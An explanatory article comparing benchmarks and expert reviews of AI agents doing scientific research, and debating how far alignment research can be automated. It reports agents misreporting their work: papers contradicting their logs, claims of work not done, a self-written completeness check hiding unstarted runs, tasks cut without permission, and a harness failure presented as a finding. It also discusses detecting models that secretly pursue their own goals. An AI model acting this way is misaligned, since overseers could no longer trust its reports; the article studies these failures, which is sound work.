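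Even modest accuracy is useful when there are many candidates. In a knockout tournament of 16, the best candidate has to win four comparisons. If it has a 67% chance of winning each one, it wins the tournament 20% of the time, whereas a random choice would pick it 6% of the time.

In the full test, the agent produced 15 candidates at each step and ran only the winner of such a tournament:

| How the agent chose a candidate | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
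|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Model read plans and code | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Model also ran five-minute pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Best validation score after running all 15 | 0.748 | – |

The last row is an upper bound, since it excludes the time needed to run the 14 losing candidates. Reading alone captured 42% of the possible gain, and the pilot experiments raised this to 70%. The evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. A run with either version had about a 59% chance of beating an unguided run on a random task, and the 95% intervals barely excluded 50%.

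Foster and colleagues also tried using the model to choose the final submission, but this did not significantly improve on taking the candidate with the best validation score.

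## How expert assessments compare with hidden scores

In autumn 2026, two benchmarks of scientific research gave seemingly contradictory results for Claude Opus 5.5. In one, it beat established expert solutions on 86 of 100 problems. In the other, it wrote 15 papers, none of which met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the research.

### A hundred problems with a metric

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) contains 100 problems drawn from active research in 23 fields, each reviewed by specialists. An agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. The benchmark compares the result with an established expert solution evaluated under comparable conditions. The official scores come from hidden tests, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

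Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so it isn't clear which agent is better. Both overtook the experts within two hours on average, mostly by adapting or combining the field's existing methods. The experts may never have tuned their solutions for these tests, whereas the agents had 12 hours to do so.

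### 135 papers and no valid one

For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to earlier papers, usually their own. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. For each follow-up, the agents received the earlier paper with its code and data. They had internet access and no time limit, and the harness restarted them up to five times if they had not finished. They had to submit a paper, their code and their experiment logs.

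Each submission had to meet three conditions:

- *Integrity* means that the paper's numbers match the logs, its description matches the code, and it claims no work that the agent didn't do.
- *Completeness* means that the submission contains everything the task requires, such as a plan written before the evaluation.
- *Sufficiency* means that the work meets the scientist's own criteria for success.

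Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents could read all the conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra, rather than the scientists, graded every submission four times, and an item passed if at least three gradings agreed that it should. The choice of judge matters here too, because the two judges that disagreed in *Beyond fabrication* were checking papers from this benchmark.

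None of the 135 submissions by nine agents met all three conditions. The table shows five of the agents, each with 15 papers:

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers passing integrity | Complete papers | Sufficient papers | Papers passing 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
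| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 114 papers failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Missing or inadequate files affected 128 submissions, while only 83 missed the scientist's targets.

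Requiring an agent to pass every item is very strict. If a rubric had 30 independent items and an agent had an 84% chance of passing each, it would pass all of them about 0.5% of the time. But strictness is only part of the explanation, since even GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the sufficiency items on just four papers. Fifteen papers per agent is also a small number. If they were a random sample of such tasks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence.

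### Why the two results are compatible

REE's problems all have a metric, while about half of the directions in *Into the Unknown* have no single metric. For those, the agent first has to decide which experiment would answer the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because no paper on the directions with a single metric passed either. One of those directions was simply to reduce the number of random probes that a training method needs.

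The benchmarks also grade different things. In REE, the score depends on how well the solution works, so an agent could misdescribe its method or leave out failed experiments without losing points. In *Into the Unknown*, one false claim makes a paper invalid, even if the method works.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs shows how an expert assessment and a hidden score can disagree. A grader that scored only an 80/20 split of the data would have recorded a success, because the agent's method beat the baseline there. But the method lost to the baseline when fitted to the full dataset, missed the target for learning from few examples, and did worse on all three materials that tested transfer. The agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper anyway.

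In another run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its launch program included only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check that used the launch program's list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, found similar cases of "circular self-verification", where an agent's check depends on the same wrong assumption as its work. A hidden test can show that the resulting solution is wrong, but not that a paper is missing an experiment.

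*Into the Unknown* examines the logs of 64 runs. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but documented it or worked around it instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the task without permission.

Even two measured criteria can give different impressions of the same agents. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tests agents on 26 physics engineering tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average normalized score of 0.474, compared with 0.397 for Opus 5.5 and 0.395 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but each met the engineering criteria on only five tasks. Astra produced a valid design on all 16 design tasks, but only two were good enough to pass. REE compares agents with an existing solution, which may itself not be good enough for practical use.

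### Six days on two unpublished papers

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, the experts who had posed the questions also graded the answers. The questions came from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for.

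Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. After five days, both agents had drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", so the researchers gave them a sixth day. They also asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. An author of each original paper then filled in a conference review:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
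| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses didn't work, and the logs showed five recurring failures:

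- **Poor judgment of what counts as an answer.** The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning weak experiments.
- **No fresh starts.** The data-shift agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one. It argued instead that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.
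- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The paper's main conclusion was that no detector was possible. A hidden test could have scored any detector the agent built, but it could not have judged that claim.

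The researchers repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did find and use data with a real-world shift, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, again ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation of results in these runs. This is surprising because the same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 papers in *Into the Unknown*. But the shadow evaluations checked for attempts to deceive the reviewer, while *Into the Unknown* counts any mismatch between paper and code. The harness probably helped too, because its instructions had the main agent double-check its subagents' work. The main agent caught five cases where subagents had invented or misreported results.

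### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, and it also grades models by hand on tasks from its staff's own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 of these tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of rubric items that the model's work meets, and the rubric lists what Epoch would expect of an employee. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at the time, but both scored 65% on the hand-graded tasks.

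In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a different pattern for their successors. The two models roughly tie on the index, but when graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

The index and the hand grades may differ because benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say the October models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

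The 17-point gap is uncertain because it comes from few tasks. If the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 9 points, and a gap of 17 would be just under two standard errors.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work can be automated. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those submissions if a human had submitted them, and someone still has to find the mistakes. But they also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks leaves the ones that models still fail, so the average score can stay low while the number of automated tasks grows.

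### How far to trust the experts

Expert grading takes days per paper, which keeps samples small. If the two shadow evaluations were a random sample, two rejections would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. The detailed reviews and logs are stronger evidence than the rejection count, because they show the same failures in both runs.

The human reviewers might have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers, or because they preferred their own approaches. But AI reviewers, which had no competing paper to defend, raised many of the same complaints, including the hand-picked data. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out that this agreement only modestly supports the human reviewers' judgments, because both papers were bad and the AI reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

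Experts also disagree with each other. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective, meaning it came from the reviewer rather than the paper. If half of the variance in each reviewer's scores is subjective, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the scores of *n* reviewers raises the share of variance that reflects the paper to *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.75 for three. Each paper in the shadow evaluations had only one set of scores, but overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are so low that ordinary disagreement between reviewers would probably not have led to acceptance.

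Experts' predictions were not very reliable either. Before the runs, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators to predict the outcome. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just couldn't abandon an early conclusion.

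There was no human control group. The reviewers compared six days of an agent's work with the standard of a leading conference, which human teams usually take months to reach. It would be fairer to give people the same six days and mix their papers anonymously with the agents'. The original authors might recognize a colleague's approach, so other experts would have to grade the papers, and they would know the question less well. Replacing people with language models would bring back another bias, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

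### Errors that reviewers may miss

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations could easily tell that the papers were bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about research that looks good but is wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, so an expert's approval doesn't show that the work is right.

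The main example is a safety assessment that estimates the probability that a new AI model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. They must judge how well this evidence predicts the model's behaviour when the stakes are real, and then combine many such results.

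A conclusion drawn from several studies together can be wrong even if each study is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the model if it were false, that chance is at least 5%.

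Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when agents do the research, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it. Copies of the same model tend to share errors, and agents can produce more studies than people can check for hidden connections. Their arguments may eventually become too complicated for people to follow.

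Science usually recovers from such errors because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until new experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, such an error might not be discovered until a dangerous model has been released.

This argument is hard to test because nobody can count undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and the cases they cite, in which models cheated or lied about finishing a task, were all detected. *Into the Unknown* partly supports their concern, because papers that looked like proper follow-ups often contradicted their own logs. It also shows that a rubric can expose many such problems by breaking a paper into small questions. Bowkis and colleagues think this approach is promising,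 but say that existing versions have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### The case for automating measurable problems

Anthropic argues from its experiment with automated alignment researchers that agents can already do research whose outcome can be scored. REE and *Singularity-Bench* (2026) support this. In *Singularity-Bench*, agents build AI systems in six end-to-end tasks, and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built reference on all six. But the other ten agents averaged 0.60, compared with 1.25 for Opus 5.5. Invention can also be hard even when there is a metric. The agents in InnovationEval had one and failed to match a published training method.

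Newer models may also do better on work without a metric. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that the shadow evaluations are already dated, citing a benchmark where Opus 4.8 scores 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. But benchmark scores can't establish whether progress on benchmarks carries over to open-ended research. *Into the Unknown* provides better evidence of improvement on such work because its conditions come from scientists. GPT-6 Astra passed far more of its rubric items than Opus 4.8, although it produced no valid papers.

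Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. People may also be able to turn some of that research into measurable problems. Anthropic's later study did this for ten alignment failures by choosing benchmarks for each. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that judging whether those benchmarks capture real safety is one of the fuzzy tasks.

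They also argue that research to make models more capable usually has measurable targets, while alignment research often doesn't. If so, agents could speed up the development of more powerful models well before anyone can rely on agents to assess whether those models are safe.
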